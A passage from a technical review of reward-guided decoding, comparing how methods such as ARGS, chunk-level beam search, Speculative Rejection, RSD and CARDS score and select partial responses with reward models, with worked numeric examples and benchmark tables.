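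Sun and colleagues measured correlation within single prompts, which is the correlation that matters for selection. The pairwise tests by Xie and colleagues and Nikulkov also compare answers to the same prompt. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* doesn't state whether its correlations pool the 50 prompts or average over them. If they are pooled, the correlation within each prompt could be much weaker than the 0.51 reported after the first block. Li and colleagues compute correlations over HH-RLHF answers for their method CARDS and don't mention calculating them separately for each prompt, so their figures are probably pooled.

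A similar problem arises within a single answer. When the software chooses the third step, the candidates usually share the first two, so most of what makes their scores high or low is the same for all of them. But the 1,000 answers in the hacking example were generated independently from the first word onward, and the answers in preference pairs don't generally share an opening either. A correlation of 0.9 among such answers could come almost entirely from their different openings, so a developer couldn't use it to judge how well the ORM ranks several third paragraphs that follow the same two.

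The differences between such candidates may also be small. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* measured the variance in scores among samples at each block position, again on 50 prompts. It fell by almost 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth, so the typical spread at least halved. The paper attributes this to the language model becoming more certain as it writes. If the samples for later blocks shared their earlier text, as they do in the paper's search method, that shared text would also explain part of the drop. The drop doesn't contradict the growing gaps that Xie and colleagues found, because the two answers in a preference pair can keep diverging.

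### Longer texts get higher scores

Longer partial responses generally scored higher in Li and colleagues' data, and on the HH-RLHF test set the highest scores that answers reached also increased with length. In Sun and colleagues' example of two answers to the hacking prompt, the refusal's score also rose, from 2.92 at the cut to 8.19 at the end, and the harmful answer's score rose from −1.88 to −0.50. The refusal scored higher at both points, but the partial scores would have been poor estimates of the final ones.

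The rise in score as a text grows distorts a ranking only when candidates differ in length. A 30-token sentence may score higher than a 12-token one because it covers more of the answer, even if the shorter one is the better start. Fixed-length blocks avoid this bias, but they cut phrases in the middle, so an ORM has to score text like "Blot the stain, then soak it in".

### Ending a step where the model is uncertain

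CARDS tries to avoid such fragments by cutting at points of high next-token entropy, which the software computes before each new token:

H = −Σ π(v) · log π(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and π(v) is the probability of v given the prompt and the text so far. If H reaches a set limit, the step ends just before the new token. Suppose that after "Blot the" the model gives "stain" a probability of 0.9 and two other words 0.05 each. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.39, and the step continues. If 25 words are equally likely at the start of the next phrase, H is about 3.2.

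Li and colleagues set the entropy limit at 3.0 for a Llama 7B model and 2.0 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, equivalent to a choice among about 20 and about 7 equally likely tokens. The limit needs adjusting for each model, and they recommend a value that divides an answer into 5 to 10 steps. The software also ends any step that grows too long, for instance at 32 tokens. If a model is confident almost everywhere, this cap could end most of the steps, and the method would then mostly divide the text into blocks of fixed length.

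Li and colleagues chose entropy over two other measures of uncertainty after trying all three on an example sentence, where entropy produced only a few high points. That is thin support for the choice of measure, but they give broader support for cutting the text by entropy. Partial scores at entropy cuts tracked final scores better than scores at fixed lengths did. They also picked the preferred answer more accurately on HH-RLHF and came closest to the accuracy on full answers. The pattern held on a second collection, UltraFeedback, with another ORM. Li and colleagues show these gains as curves but don't state their size in the text. One of their plots compares the full answer with the same answer minus its last step, where we should expect a close match because most steps have at most 20 tokens.

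Even a reward model trained to score individual steps gives a less informative score when the step is unfinished. In mathematics, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) used process reward model (PRM) scores for half-written steps to predict the scores for the complete steps. With one 7-billion-parameter PRM, a straight-line fit explained 63% of the variation in the complete-step scores, and the rest depended on the second half of the step or on noise.

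### Full stops did at least as well

Li and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, which ends a step whenever the model writes a full stop. They ran both versions with Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF:

| Where a step ends | ORM score | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating | Language model calls | ORM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29 |
| Full stop | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 | 39 |

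The full-stop rule scored higher than the entropy rule on all three measures of quality, though the judges' ratings differ by only 0.14 and 0.07 on a ten-point scale. It also needed 55% more calls to the language model and 34% more to the ORM. Li and colleagues suggest that the entropy rule needs fewer calls because its steps are shorter, so the software throws away less text when it rejects one.

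The extra calls make the comparison harder to interpret, because the full-stop version wrote and discarded more text and so had more chances to find something good. But more computation doesn't reliably raise the score in CARDS. In another test, with the Llama model, the target score was raised in two steps. Calls to the language model rose from 612 to 744 to 917, while the average ORM score rose from 8.08 to 8.71 and then fell to 8.48. The sensible conclusion is that the entropy rule saves computation, and that sentence ends are at least as good for scoring the text as the points the rule chooses.

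In another of their experiments, badly placed cuts clearly made it harder to reach a high ORM score but had a modest effect on quality as GPT-4 judged it. When their software writes several answers at once, it ends the current step in all of them together, once the average entropy across the batch is high enough, so the cuts no longer suit any one answer. The ORM score fell from 12.17 for single answers to 10.78 for batches of two and 9.74 for batches of four. GPT-4's ratings fell much less, from 7.66 to 7.41 and 7.48.

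### Tokens, blocks, sentences and paragraphs

Very short steps give worse results than moderate ones in most tests. Xie and colleagues ran their eight-sample search with steps of 1 token and of 30 tokens. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, the average ORM score was 3.08 with 1-token steps and 3.67 with 30-token steps. GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as unguided ones in 59% of cases with 1-token steps and 66% with 30-token steps. A smaller Llama model showed a similar difference. On summaries of Reddit posts, the smaller model's ORM score was higher with 1-token steps (1.43 against 1.13), but the summaries overlapped less with the human-written references.

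Unreliable scores at arbitrary tokens, a lack of variety among the samples, or both could explain why one-token steps work poorly. Eight samples of a single token often include several repeats, which leaves the ORM few distinct options to choose from.

Xie and colleagues also ran CARDS, which scored below the 30-token blocks on HH-RLHF. This isn't a fair test of entropy-based cuts, because they set the entropy threshold at 7.0. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of a choice among about 1,100 equally likely tokens. A language model is rarely that uncertain, so most of their steps must have ended for some other reason.

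Short steps also cause a problem when the language model and the ORM divide text into tokens differently. The software must then pass plain text between them, and a new token from the language model may not add a token to the ORM's input. Li and colleagues found that this lowered the quality of answers from ARGS, which scores the text after every token.

Cutting a text into steps can also affect the model that generates it. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, point out that guided systems usually rebuild the prompt after each step by joining the chosen text to what came before. This can change how the model tokenizes the text around spaces, which can change the probabilities of the next token. Their method avoids this by carrying the model's internal state forward between steps. For general question answering,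 where they see no clear steps, they still score partial responses with an ORM trained on complete ones, although they note the mismatch.

Systems from 2025 differ in the units they use. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* uses blocks of 32 tokens for dialogue and argues that fixed blocks are enough, while RSD ends a step at a blank line. A blank line suits worked mathematics, where each paragraph tends to hold one stage of the solution. Paragraphs in general writing vary far more. In a story, a paragraph can be a single short line of dialogue. A short reply about a wine stain may be only one paragraph, so the ORM scores only the finished answer and the software can't intervene earlier.

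A rule that ends a step at every full stop will wrongly cut after "Dr." and after the "1." in a numbered list, and it may not split a bulleted list at all. A sentence splitter that recognises these cases would give the ORM more natural units. Sentences still differ in length, so a developer who ranks them has to allow for the advantage of longer text. None of the experiments above compares sentence ends with paragraph breaks using the same ORM.

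These results are also weak evidence about long documents. The HH-RLHF tests of CARDS and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* limit answers to 128 tokens, and Xie and colleagues report agreement only for openings of up to 50 tokens. Sun and colleagues made their cut at 256 tokens, about 200 English words. Most of the plot of a 2,000-word story is still to come at that point, so a good correlation on short chatbot replies gives little reason to trust the score of the story's first page.

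## Choosing steps by ranking candidates

The software collects several candidates for the same prompt, ranks them by score and keeps the one or few with the highest scores. Ranking only requires that better candidates score higher than worse ones, so partial scores can be useful even when they predict final scores poorly.

Adding the same constant to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate ranks first. If three candidates score 4.2, 3.1 and −0.5, subtracting 6 from each gives −1.8, −2.9 and −6.5, and the first is still the best. This is useful with ORMs because Bradley–Terry training leaves the overall level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. But ranking doesn't remove the advantage of longer text when candidates differ in length, because that advantage isn't the same for every candidate.

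### ARGS: ranking the next token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply ranking to every token. At each position the software takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, and runs the ORM on the k results. It then computes a total for each token v, where y is the text so far and w is the weight on the ORM's score:

total(v) = log π(v | x, y) + w · r(x, y + v)

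The greedy version of ARGS appends the token with the highest total. Another version draws a token at random, with higher totals more likely.

Suppose a user wants help declining a wedding invitation, and the reply so far is "I'm". With w = 1.5, three likely tokens compare like this:

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | ORM score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.4 | −0.09 |
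| sorry | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| busy | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.6 | −2.51 |

ARGS writes "sorry", although "so" was more probable. Adding 10 to every ORM score would add 15 to every total and leave the choice unchanged. But the spacing between scores matters, unlike in a plain ranking, because the ORM's preference has to outweigh a difference in log-probability. At w = 0.5, ARGS writes "so", because its total is −0.49 and the total for "sorry" is −0.75. A developer who switches to an ORM with more widely spread scores has to choose w again. Khanov and colleagues used 1.5 with a LLaMA model and 2 with OPT models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which runs ARGS as a baseline, uses 0.5 or 1. Its version of ARGS adds the ORM's score to the language model's raw output for each token instead of the log-probability. Both versions pick the same token, since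 converting raw outputs to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount.

On HH-RLHF, ARGS raised the average ORM score by 19.56% over always choosing the most probable token. This is weak evidence of quality because the same ORM guided the generation and scored the results. The percentage also depends on where the scale's zero is set, so adding 10 to every score would shrink it. GPT-4's ratings on 300 prompts are more informative. ARGS won or tied in 64.33% of comparisons with the most-probable-token baseline, but in only 54.33% of comparisons with top-k sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. Since these figures include ties, ARGS may have beaten top-k sampling no more often than it lost.

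Khanov and colleagues also found that raising the weight w helped only up to a point, after which the average ORM score of the finished answers fell. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards. If the ORM's scores for partial answers were good forecasts of its final scores, giving the partial scores more weight shouldn't lower the final ones.

Studies disagree somewhat about how ARGS compares with training the language model itself. On a second dataset, Khanov and colleagues measured an average score of 5.98 for ARGS and 5.88 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Rashid and colleagues report that ARGS did worse than trained models in their own tests and blame the ORM's partial scores.

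### Chunk-level beam search: ranking blocks

Ranking longer pieces of text gives the ORM more information. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced chunk-level beam search. Its three settings are the number of partial responses to keep (W), the number of continuations to write for each (K) and the length of a continuation in tokens (L). At each step, the language model writes K continuations for each of the W partial responses. The scorer ranks all W × K results together, and the search keeps the top W. When all W are complete, the search returns the one with the highest score.

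Suppose W = 2, K = 2, and the software has kept two openings, P and Q. The continuations of P score 3.0 and 2.6, and those of Q score 2.4 and 1.9. The software keeps both continuations of P and drops Q. Keeping several partial responses protects against one bad choice, but those responses can quickly end up sharing most of their text.

Best-of-N is the special case with W = 1, K = N and no limit on L. The method becomes ordinary token-level beam search when L = 1 and every possible token is a continuation.

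Zhou and colleagues scored candidates by the difference in log-probability between a small tuned language model and its untuned version, rather than with an ORM. They acknowledge the common criticism that beam search is short-sighted, because scores partway through usually correlate poorly with the final result. They respond that, in theory, their score tracks the value of the partial response minus the value of the bare prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it still leaves the candidates ranked by value. This is the value under an ideally tuned model, which may not be the model that finishes the text. The argument doesn't automatically extend to an ORM used in the same place.

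Xie and colleagues made that substitution, with W = 8, K = 8 and L = 30. The model therefore wrote 64 continuations at each step, about as much text as best-of-64 writes. They ran the other methods with the same ORM, which allows a fairly direct comparison on HH-RLHF. The win-or-tie rates are GPT-4's judgements against unguided answers:

| Method | ORM score, Llama 3B | Win or tie, 3B | ORM score, Llama 8B | Win or tie, 8B |
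|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 2.51 | 56.33% | 2.72 | 52.67% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 3.09 | 68.00% | 3.67 | 66.00% |
| Best-of-16 | 3.03 | 69.00% | 3.26 | 67.33% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.26 | 71.67% | 3.50 | 70.33% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search reached the highest ORM score of the four methods, but GPT-4 preferred the answers from best-of-64 and even those from best-of-16, which generated a quarter as much text. The differences in GPT-4's judgements are small. The percentages are in thirds of a point, which would fit a test of 300 prompts, and if the test was that size, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that ranking unfinished text works better than ranking finished text on dialogue.

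Beam search did better on summaries of Reddit posts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.13 against 0.88 for best-of-64, and its summaries overlapped more with human-written ones. A summary is short and the post largely determines its content, so the rest of a summary is probably easier to predict from its opening than the rest of a chatbot reply is.

### Speculative Rejection: starting with many and dropping the worst

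While a model generates text, the GPU stores intermediate results for every response, and these take up more memory with each token. Best-of-N has to start with few enough responses that they all still fit in memory when they are long, so much of the memory is unused at the beginning. Sun and colleagues use this memory by starting far more responses than would fit at full length, for instance 5,000.

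When memory is about to run out, the ORM scores all the partial responses and the software drops a fraction α of them, those with the lowest scores. The survivors continue until memory runs short again. At the end, the software returns the finished answer with the highest score. The cutoff in each round is a quantile of the current scores:

cutoff = q_α( r₁, r₂, …, r_b )

where r₁ to r_b are the scores of the b responses in the batch, and q_α is the value that a fraction α of them fall below. A response survives if its score is at least the cutoff. This looks like a threshold, but it is a ranking. Adding 10 to all the scores raises the cutoff by 10, and the same responses survive.

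The quantile also includes the scores of finished answers, so a few short, tidy ones in the batch can raise the cutoff for responses that are still developing.

Suppose eight wedding toasts reach 200 tokens when memory runs short, and α is 0.5. Each toast would run to 600 tokens. The last column gives the score that each would get if the model finished it:

| Toast | Partial score | After the round | Final score if finished |
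|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | continues | 3.0 |
| B | 1.7 | continues | 4.1 |
| C | 1.4 | continues | 2.2 |
| D | 0.9 | continues | 3.6 |
| E | 0.6 | dropped | 2.5 |
| F | 0.2 | dropped | 5.2 |
| G | −0.5 | dropped | 1.0 |
| H | −1.3 | dropped | −0.4 |

The cutoff is the median score, 0.75, which is halfway between the scores of D and E. If there are no further rounds, the software returns B, with a final score of 4.1. Best-of-8 would have returned F, with 5.2. Toast F opens with a long story about a stolen bicycle, and only the last lines reveal that this is how the couple met. Compared with best-of-8, the round reduced the text generated from 4,800 tokens to 3,200 and lowered the final score by 1.1 points.

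A lower α of 0.25 would have dropped only G and H. It would have kept toast F, but the model would have written 4,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off in their tests, where a lower α gave higher final scores but took slightly longer.

Dropping F is irreversible because Speculative Rejection never returns to a response it has rejected, as *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) points out. It doesn't branch from the survivors either, so the pool of candidates can only shrink. The argument for the method is that a very large batch should contain several responses nearly as good as the best one, and only one of them needs to survive.

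For mathematics problems, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* proves that, under assumptions it calls mild, the chance of dropping the best candidate falls exponentially as the partial text gets longer. That result concerns PRMs, however, and a longer opening may help very little in ranking toasts that depend on their last lines.

### Why nobody can know the ideal cutoff

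In the toast example, the ideal cutoff is 0.2, the partial score of F, because a higher cutoff would discard the best answer and a lower one would save no more text. For Sun and colleagues' hacking prompt, the ideal cutoff was 2.92, the score of the best refusal at token 256. Using it would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens.

The software can find that number only by finishing every answer to see which scores highest, so the cutoff would save no computation. It can't reuse the number from another prompt, because scores differ widely between prompts. Even for one prompt, the ideal cutoff depends on the token at which the cut is made, since the same refusal would have had a different score at token 100.

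The 85.5% is therefore an upper limit for one cut on one prompt, and it also depends on length. If every answer were 512 tokens long, stopping at token 256 could save at most half the text. Speculative Rejection replaces the unknown cutoff with a fixed fraction, which will be too harsh for some prompts and too lenient for others. Sun and colleagues suggest adapting the fraction to the prompt as future work.

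### How Speculative Rejection compares with best-of-N

Sun and colleagues tested Speculative Rejection on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. One GPU could hold 120 complete answers at once, so they used best-of-120 as the baseline and repeatedly doubled N up to 3,840, which corresponds to 32 GPUs. With Llama-3-8B and an ORM based on Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection on one GPU matched scores that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach at a similar speed.

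Some of that saving may come from better software. Speculative Rejection ran on a purpose-built system that managed memory carefully, while best-of-N used a standard library function. Sun and colleagues note that this function's efficiency varies by model.

They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers with those from best-of-120, this time with ArmoRM as the scorer and α = 0.5. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over best-of-120.

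| Language model | Best-of-960 | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.50% | 76.13% | 69.42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.20% | 59.19% | 73.60% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.39% | 53.36% | 55.50% |

On Mistral-7B, the method falls between best-of-960 and best-of-3,840, which is still good for a single GPU. The 14-point lead on Llama-3-8B is odd. Quadrupling N from 960 to 3,840 did not improve best-of-N, so a higher ORM score alone is unlikely to explain the lead. Longer answers don't explain it either, because the lead grows to 20 points after correcting for length.

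The gain was smallest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three already tuned to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues explain that the model writes shorter answers, so memory runs short less often and there are fewer rounds of rejection. Most chatbots are tuned this way, so the Instruct row is probably the best guide for a developer.

### Counting the model calls

Ranking small steps wastes little text but runs the ORM very often, while ranking whole answers does the reverse. Li and colleagues counted calls to the language model and to the ORM for answers of up to 128 tokens, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF. The last column gives GPT-4's ratings from their quality tests, in which unguided answers averaged 5.26 out of 10.

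| Method | Language model calls | Scorer calls | Minutes per 100 answers | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 | 5.80 |
| Token-level search (ARGS) | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 | 5.82 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 | 6.05 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 | 6.28 |

Best-of-20 generates 20 answers of 128 tokens each, or 2,560 tokens in total, and scores each answer once. Token-level search generates only the 128 tokens it keeps, but it scores 40 candidates for each token, which takes 5,120 scorer calls. The two methods took equally long and produced answers of almost exactly the same quality.

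The count somewhat overstates how many scorer calls ARGS needs. Khanov and colleagues found little difference between using 40 candidates and 10, and 10 would need only 1,280 calls. With 10 candidates and a smaller language model, they found that generation took only 1.9 times as long as it did without guidance.

TreeBoN and CARDS both work in segments and need far fewer calls in total. TreeBoN ranks segments in a tree, but it scores them with a preference-trained language model instead of an ORM. CARDS uses an ORM but accepts or rejects one segment at a time, so its result is better evidence for segment-sized steps than for ranking.

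The totals also measure computation, not how long a user waits. A developer with enough GPUs can generate all the best-of-N answers in parallel, so the wait hardly grows with N, but stepwise methods have to finish ranking one step before starting the next.

### Recent work on open-ended tasks

How a developer spreads candidates over the answer can matter as much as how many there are. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* ranks fixed-length blocks with a preference model and draws most of its candidates early. In its example, a uniform schedule draws three candidates for each of four blocks, while a decaying schedule draws six, three, two and one, both totaling 12. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the decaying schedule beat a best-of-30 baseline with the same compute on all eight language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, its answers beat unguided ones 78.00% of the time, compared with 68.67% for best-of-30.

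Beam search also worked best when it was widest at the start. With Llama-3.1-8B, its win rate was then 82.17%, compared with 78.45% when the width was uniform and 75.33% when it was widest at the end. Early candidates differ more from one another, so an extra one is more likely to be an improvement.

This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues' comparison, in which best-of-64 performed better. The scorers may explain part of the difference. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* used a DeBERTa model, which processes a partial answer much like any other short text, while Xie and colleagues used an ORM based on Gemma, which processes text only from left to right. The tasks also favoured early effort, because the dialogue tests were mainly about avoiding harm, and the first sentence often determines whether the model refuses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* acknowledges that a plot twist in creative writing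 might warrant more candidates than the opening, but its experiments included no stories.

By 2026, some researchers were ranking partial responses with a prompted language model instead of an ORM. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge receives the question, a list of criteria and a partial response, then scores the response from 0 to 100 for its *potential* to become a good complete answer. ORMs are never trained to make such a forecast. The largest of three beam searches wrote 20 continuations per step and kept five. Larger searches always did better than smaller ones, and most searches beat writing an answer directly, but with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, searching did worse than not searching. When the same kind of judge ranked finished answers, quality rose consistently with the number of answers. Since a judge explicitly told to look ahead sometimes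 fails to guide the search well, an ordinary preference ORM is unlikely to be more dependable.

### When every candidate is poor

Ranking selects a candidate even when all of them are bad. Suppose a reply about a wine stain has reached "Blot the stain, then", and the model offers three continuations: iron the shirt dry, put it in the tumble dryer, or use a hairdryer on the hottest setting. All three can set the stain. If they score −1.0, −1.4 and −2.2, the software keeps the advice to iron, just as it would if the scores were 9.0, 8.6 and 7.8. Ranking is convenient for ORMs because a constant added to every score cancels out, but this also removes any sign that the whole set is bad.

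Long answers often include a step where none of the candidates is acceptable, even when each step has many. Suppose each continuation has a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. With eight candidates per step, the chance that none is acceptable is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The chance of this happening at least once in ten steps is about 45%. With four candidates per step, it is about 94%. In practice the candidates aren't independent, because they come from the same model and continue the same text. If that text has already gone wrong, most of them will probably continue the error.

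Best-of-N also returns its top-ranked candidate when all of them are bad, but each candidate starts from scratch, so it doesn't have to build on an earlier mistake. Beam search can recover if another of its partial responses avoided the mistake and hasn't been dropped. Speculative Rejection can't generate new candidates to replace bad ones. Drawing more candidates at every step helps, but most of the extra computation goes to steps that already had a good candidate. To draw more only where needed, the software would have to compare each step's best score with a fixed threshold and draw again when the score falls below it.

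## Choosing steps by a threshold

When the software compares each step's score with a fixed threshold, it can reject a step even if no better one is available. It needs only one candidate at a time and uses extra computation only where a step scores below the threshold. The drawback is that the score's absolute value now matters, while ranking uses only the order of the candidates' scores.

### The RSD algorithm

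RSD, the method from *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, keeps the draft model's step if its score reaches a threshold, δ, and otherwise has the target model write that step. This repeats until either model writes an end-of-answer marker or the text reaches a maximum length. RSD never scores the target model's step, so it keeps that step even if it is worse than the one it replaced.

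RSD takes its name from an older technique, speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes a few tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. The software accepts or rejects each token based on the probabilities the two models assign it, so that the final text has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone. This guarantee slows generation, because the software often rejects a good sentence that the large model would have worded differently. RSD gives up the guarantee and accepts any wording that scores well enough.

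On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, RSD solved 88.0% using a 7-billion-parameter draft model, a 72-billion-parameter target and a PRM. The target alone solved 85.6% and needed about 4.4 times as much computation. The theory behind the threshold explains how a mixture of two models can outperform the better one.

### The best threshold for a single step

Take one point in the text. Let r be the score of the step that the draft model has proposed, and R the average score of the steps that the target model would write there. Accepting the draft step earns r, and rejecting it earns R on average. Over all the steps that the draft model might propose,

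expected score = R + average of a · (r − R)

where a is 1 if the software accepts the step and 0 if it doesn't. Each accepted step adds r − R to the sum, so the software should accept exactly those steps with r ≥ R. Without any limit on cost, the best δ is therefore R.

Suppose the draft model has five equally likely next paragraphs, with scores of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the target model's paragraphs average 0.7. With δ = 0.7, the software accepts the first two and has the target model rewrite the other three. The expected score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.77. This is higher than both the draft model's average of 0.59 and the target model's 0.7, because the software keeps a draft paragraph only when it scores above the target's average.

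Now suppose the developer can afford to have the target model write at most a share γ of the steps. If δ = R would send it more than that, the software has to accept some steps that score below R, and it loses least by accepting the best of them. The standard way to find the cutoff is to charge a price λ for every call to the target model. A rejected step then earns R − λ, so the rule becomes

accept if r ≥ R − λ

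The penalty for each call is 0 if the cap makes no difference, and otherwise just high enough to keep the calls within the cap. In the example, a cap of 40% forces the software to accept three of the five paragraphs. A penalty of 0.1 does this by lowering δ to 0.6, and the expected score falls from 0.77 to 0.75.

The appendix of the RSD paper has R + λ instead, a sign error that arises because the constraint enters the proof's objective with the wrong sign. With a plus sign, a tighter cap on target calls would raise the threshold and increase the number of calls. In the example, δ would be 0.8 and the target would write 60% of the paragraphs, although the cap is 40%. The inequality in the proof's last line is also reversed, so it would accept low scores and reject high ones.

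The proposition in the main text has the inequality the right way round, but it describes the best δ as the largest one that respects the cap. That is correct only when the cap binds. With a cap of 90%, the largest permitted threshold in the example is 0.95, which would replace a paragraph worth 0.8 with one worth 0.7 on average. A version that covers both cases is

δ = min(R, q_γ)

where q_γ is the score that a share γ of the draft model's steps fall below.

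The proof makes two assumptions that matter a great deal for open-ended writing. It treats the score as the quality the developer wants, so it gives the best threshold for raising the score, whatever the score measures. It also accounts only for the next step. In the earlier ghost-story example, the slow opening scored −0.8 but led to stories that averaged 2.4. If the target model's openings averaged 0.5, the "optimal" threshold would discard the slow opening, because the calculation leaves out the rest of the story.

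The theory allows δ to vary with R, which changes from one point in the text to the next. But finding R requires running the target model, which is the computation that RSD is meant to avoid. The RSD experiments therefore use a single δ for every step of every problem.

### Tuning δ for a PRM

The PRM in the main experiments returns scores between 0 and 1. The percentages below are the share of answers that are correct. In both cases, the draft model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the target model and PRM have 7 billion each. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

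| δ | MATH500, mathematical models | GPQA, general models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83.6% | 29.8% |
| 0.7 | 84.6% | 20.2% |
| 0.8 | 83.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.9 | 83.4% | 26.8% |
| Target model alone | 83.2% | 28.8% |

Accuracy on MATH500 peaks at a threshold of 0.7, but only by a small margin. One percentage point is five problems, and every threshold in the table does at least as well as the target model alone. The division of work between the models is more impressive. At δ = 0.7 the draft model solved 48% of the problems without help, ranging from 84% of the easiest to 19% of the hardest. A single fixed threshold therefore brought in the target model more often on harder problems, which is possible only if a score of 0.7 means something similar from problem to problem. The same δ also worked with four different PRMs. Their accuracy averaged over six benchmarks was between 65.9% and 66.5%, against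 65.3% for the target model alone.

The results on GPQA are less reassuring. Keeping δ = 0.7 from mathematics gave 20.2%, which is worse than guessing and 8.6 points below the target model alone. The tuned threshold of 0.6 gave 29.8%, but the RSD paper chose it by its results on the same questions, which inflates the score. With a smaller PRM and the same two language models, however, 0.7 was the best threshold (31.3%) and 0.6 the worst (22.2%). The test has only 198 questions, so some of this variation is chance. Even so, nothing in these results would help a developer choose δ for a new task without testing it on that task.

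The theory assumes that the target model's steps are on average at least as good as the draft model's, but this does not hold on a third benchmark, the science part of MMLU. With the general models, accuracy fell steadily from 66.3% at δ = 0.6 to 56.1% at δ = 0.9, close to the 57.4% that the target model got alone. A majority vote over 16 of the draft model's answers got 67.2%. The draft model was probably the better of the two on these questions, so a stricter threshold meant that the weaker model wrote more of the steps.

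The RSD paper also compared the hard cutoff with four softer rules, which turn the score into a probability of accepting the step:

- a constant p, which ignores the score
- the score itself, clipped to lie between 0 and 1
- r / (1 + r), with negative results set to 0
- a logistic curve centred on δ

With similar amounts of compute, the hard cutoff was the most accurate and the constant the least. The theory predicts the hard cutoff's advantage, because each step adds a · (r − R + λ) to the objective, so no value of a between 0 and 1 can beat both 0 and 1. But that argument assumes the scores are accurate. The paper suggests that a smooth rule might work better with a noisy scorer, and an ORM on unfinished text is surely noisier than a mathematical PRM on complete steps.

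### Why a preference ORM has no natural threshold

A PRM trained on right-or-wrong labels can't raise all its scores without increasing its training loss. For example, if the steps it scores at 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, scoring them at 0.99 would increase the loss. A given score therefore means roughly the same thing for every prompt.

Training a preference ORM does not give 0, or any other score, the same meaning across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a different constant, c(x), to all the scores for each prompt x would not change the loss.

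Take two prompts, one asking for a packing list for a week of camping and the other for help with an apology to a sister. For each, the draft model proposes a good, a fair and a poor first paragraph, 1.5 points apart. The ORM's scores happen to sit around 4 for the first prompt and around −3 for the second:

| First paragraph | Packing list | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Fair | 4.0 | −3.0 |
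| Poor | 2.5 | −4.5 |

With δ = 0, the software accepts every paragraph of the packing list, including the poor one, and rejects every paragraph of the apology, including the good one. The user gets a packing list from the small model alone and pays for the large model throughout the apology. No single δ works for both prompts, even though the ORM ranks the three paragraphs correctly for each. A δ above 2.5 starts to filter the packing list but still rejects every paragraph of the apology, while a δ of −1.5 or lower accepts some paragraphs of the apology but also every paragraph of the packing list.

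Using the σ function to map the scores to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help either. The packing-list scores become 0.996, 0.982 and 0.924 and the apology scores become 0.182, 0.047 and 0.011, so a threshold of 0.7 leads to the same mistakes. A PRM's threshold works across prompts because of the labels the PRM was trained on, not because its scores are bounded.

Some of the soft rules also fail on unbounded scores. For example, r / (1 + r) equals 2 when r = −2 and −1 when r = −0.5, so the software would always accept a step that scored −2 but never one that scored −0.5.

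A real ORM's c(x) can't vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, but score levels do differ between ORMs. Li and colleagues used two ORMs to score unguided answers from the same Llama model. The average was 5.80 under one and 1.58 under the other, so a threshold of 4 would pass a typical answer under the first and fail it under the second. These averages count against their suggestion that thresholds can stay fairly constant from model to model, which they base on the two ORMs' similar mean scores on HH-RLHF. Similar means over a whole dataset also wouldn't reveal differences between prompts.

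OpenAI shifts the scores so that labellers' answers average 0. This has the same limitation, because it corrects the average over all prompts but not the differences between prompts. RSD's AlpacaEval experiment used a preference ORM with δ = 0 and made no correction for individual prompts.

### CARDS: a threshold that depends on the prompt and the length

CARDS, a method from Li and colleagues, uses a preference ORM and partly solves this problem. It has no second language model, so when it rejects a segment, the same model generates another from the same point until one passes.

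Its threshold starts between the score of the prompt with no answer, r(x), and a goal r*, which is the final score that the developer hopes to reach:

r₀ = (1 − α) · r(x) + α · r*

It then rises in a straight line with the length t of the text, and reaches the goal at length n:

τ(t) = r₀ + t · (r* − r₀) / n

The threshold rises because longer texts tend to score higher. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the threshold starts halfway between the prompt's score and the goal. They want it fairly high at the beginning because they consider the early segments the most important.

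A segment that reaches the threshold always passes. One that falls short still passes with probability

exp( (r − τ(t)) / β )

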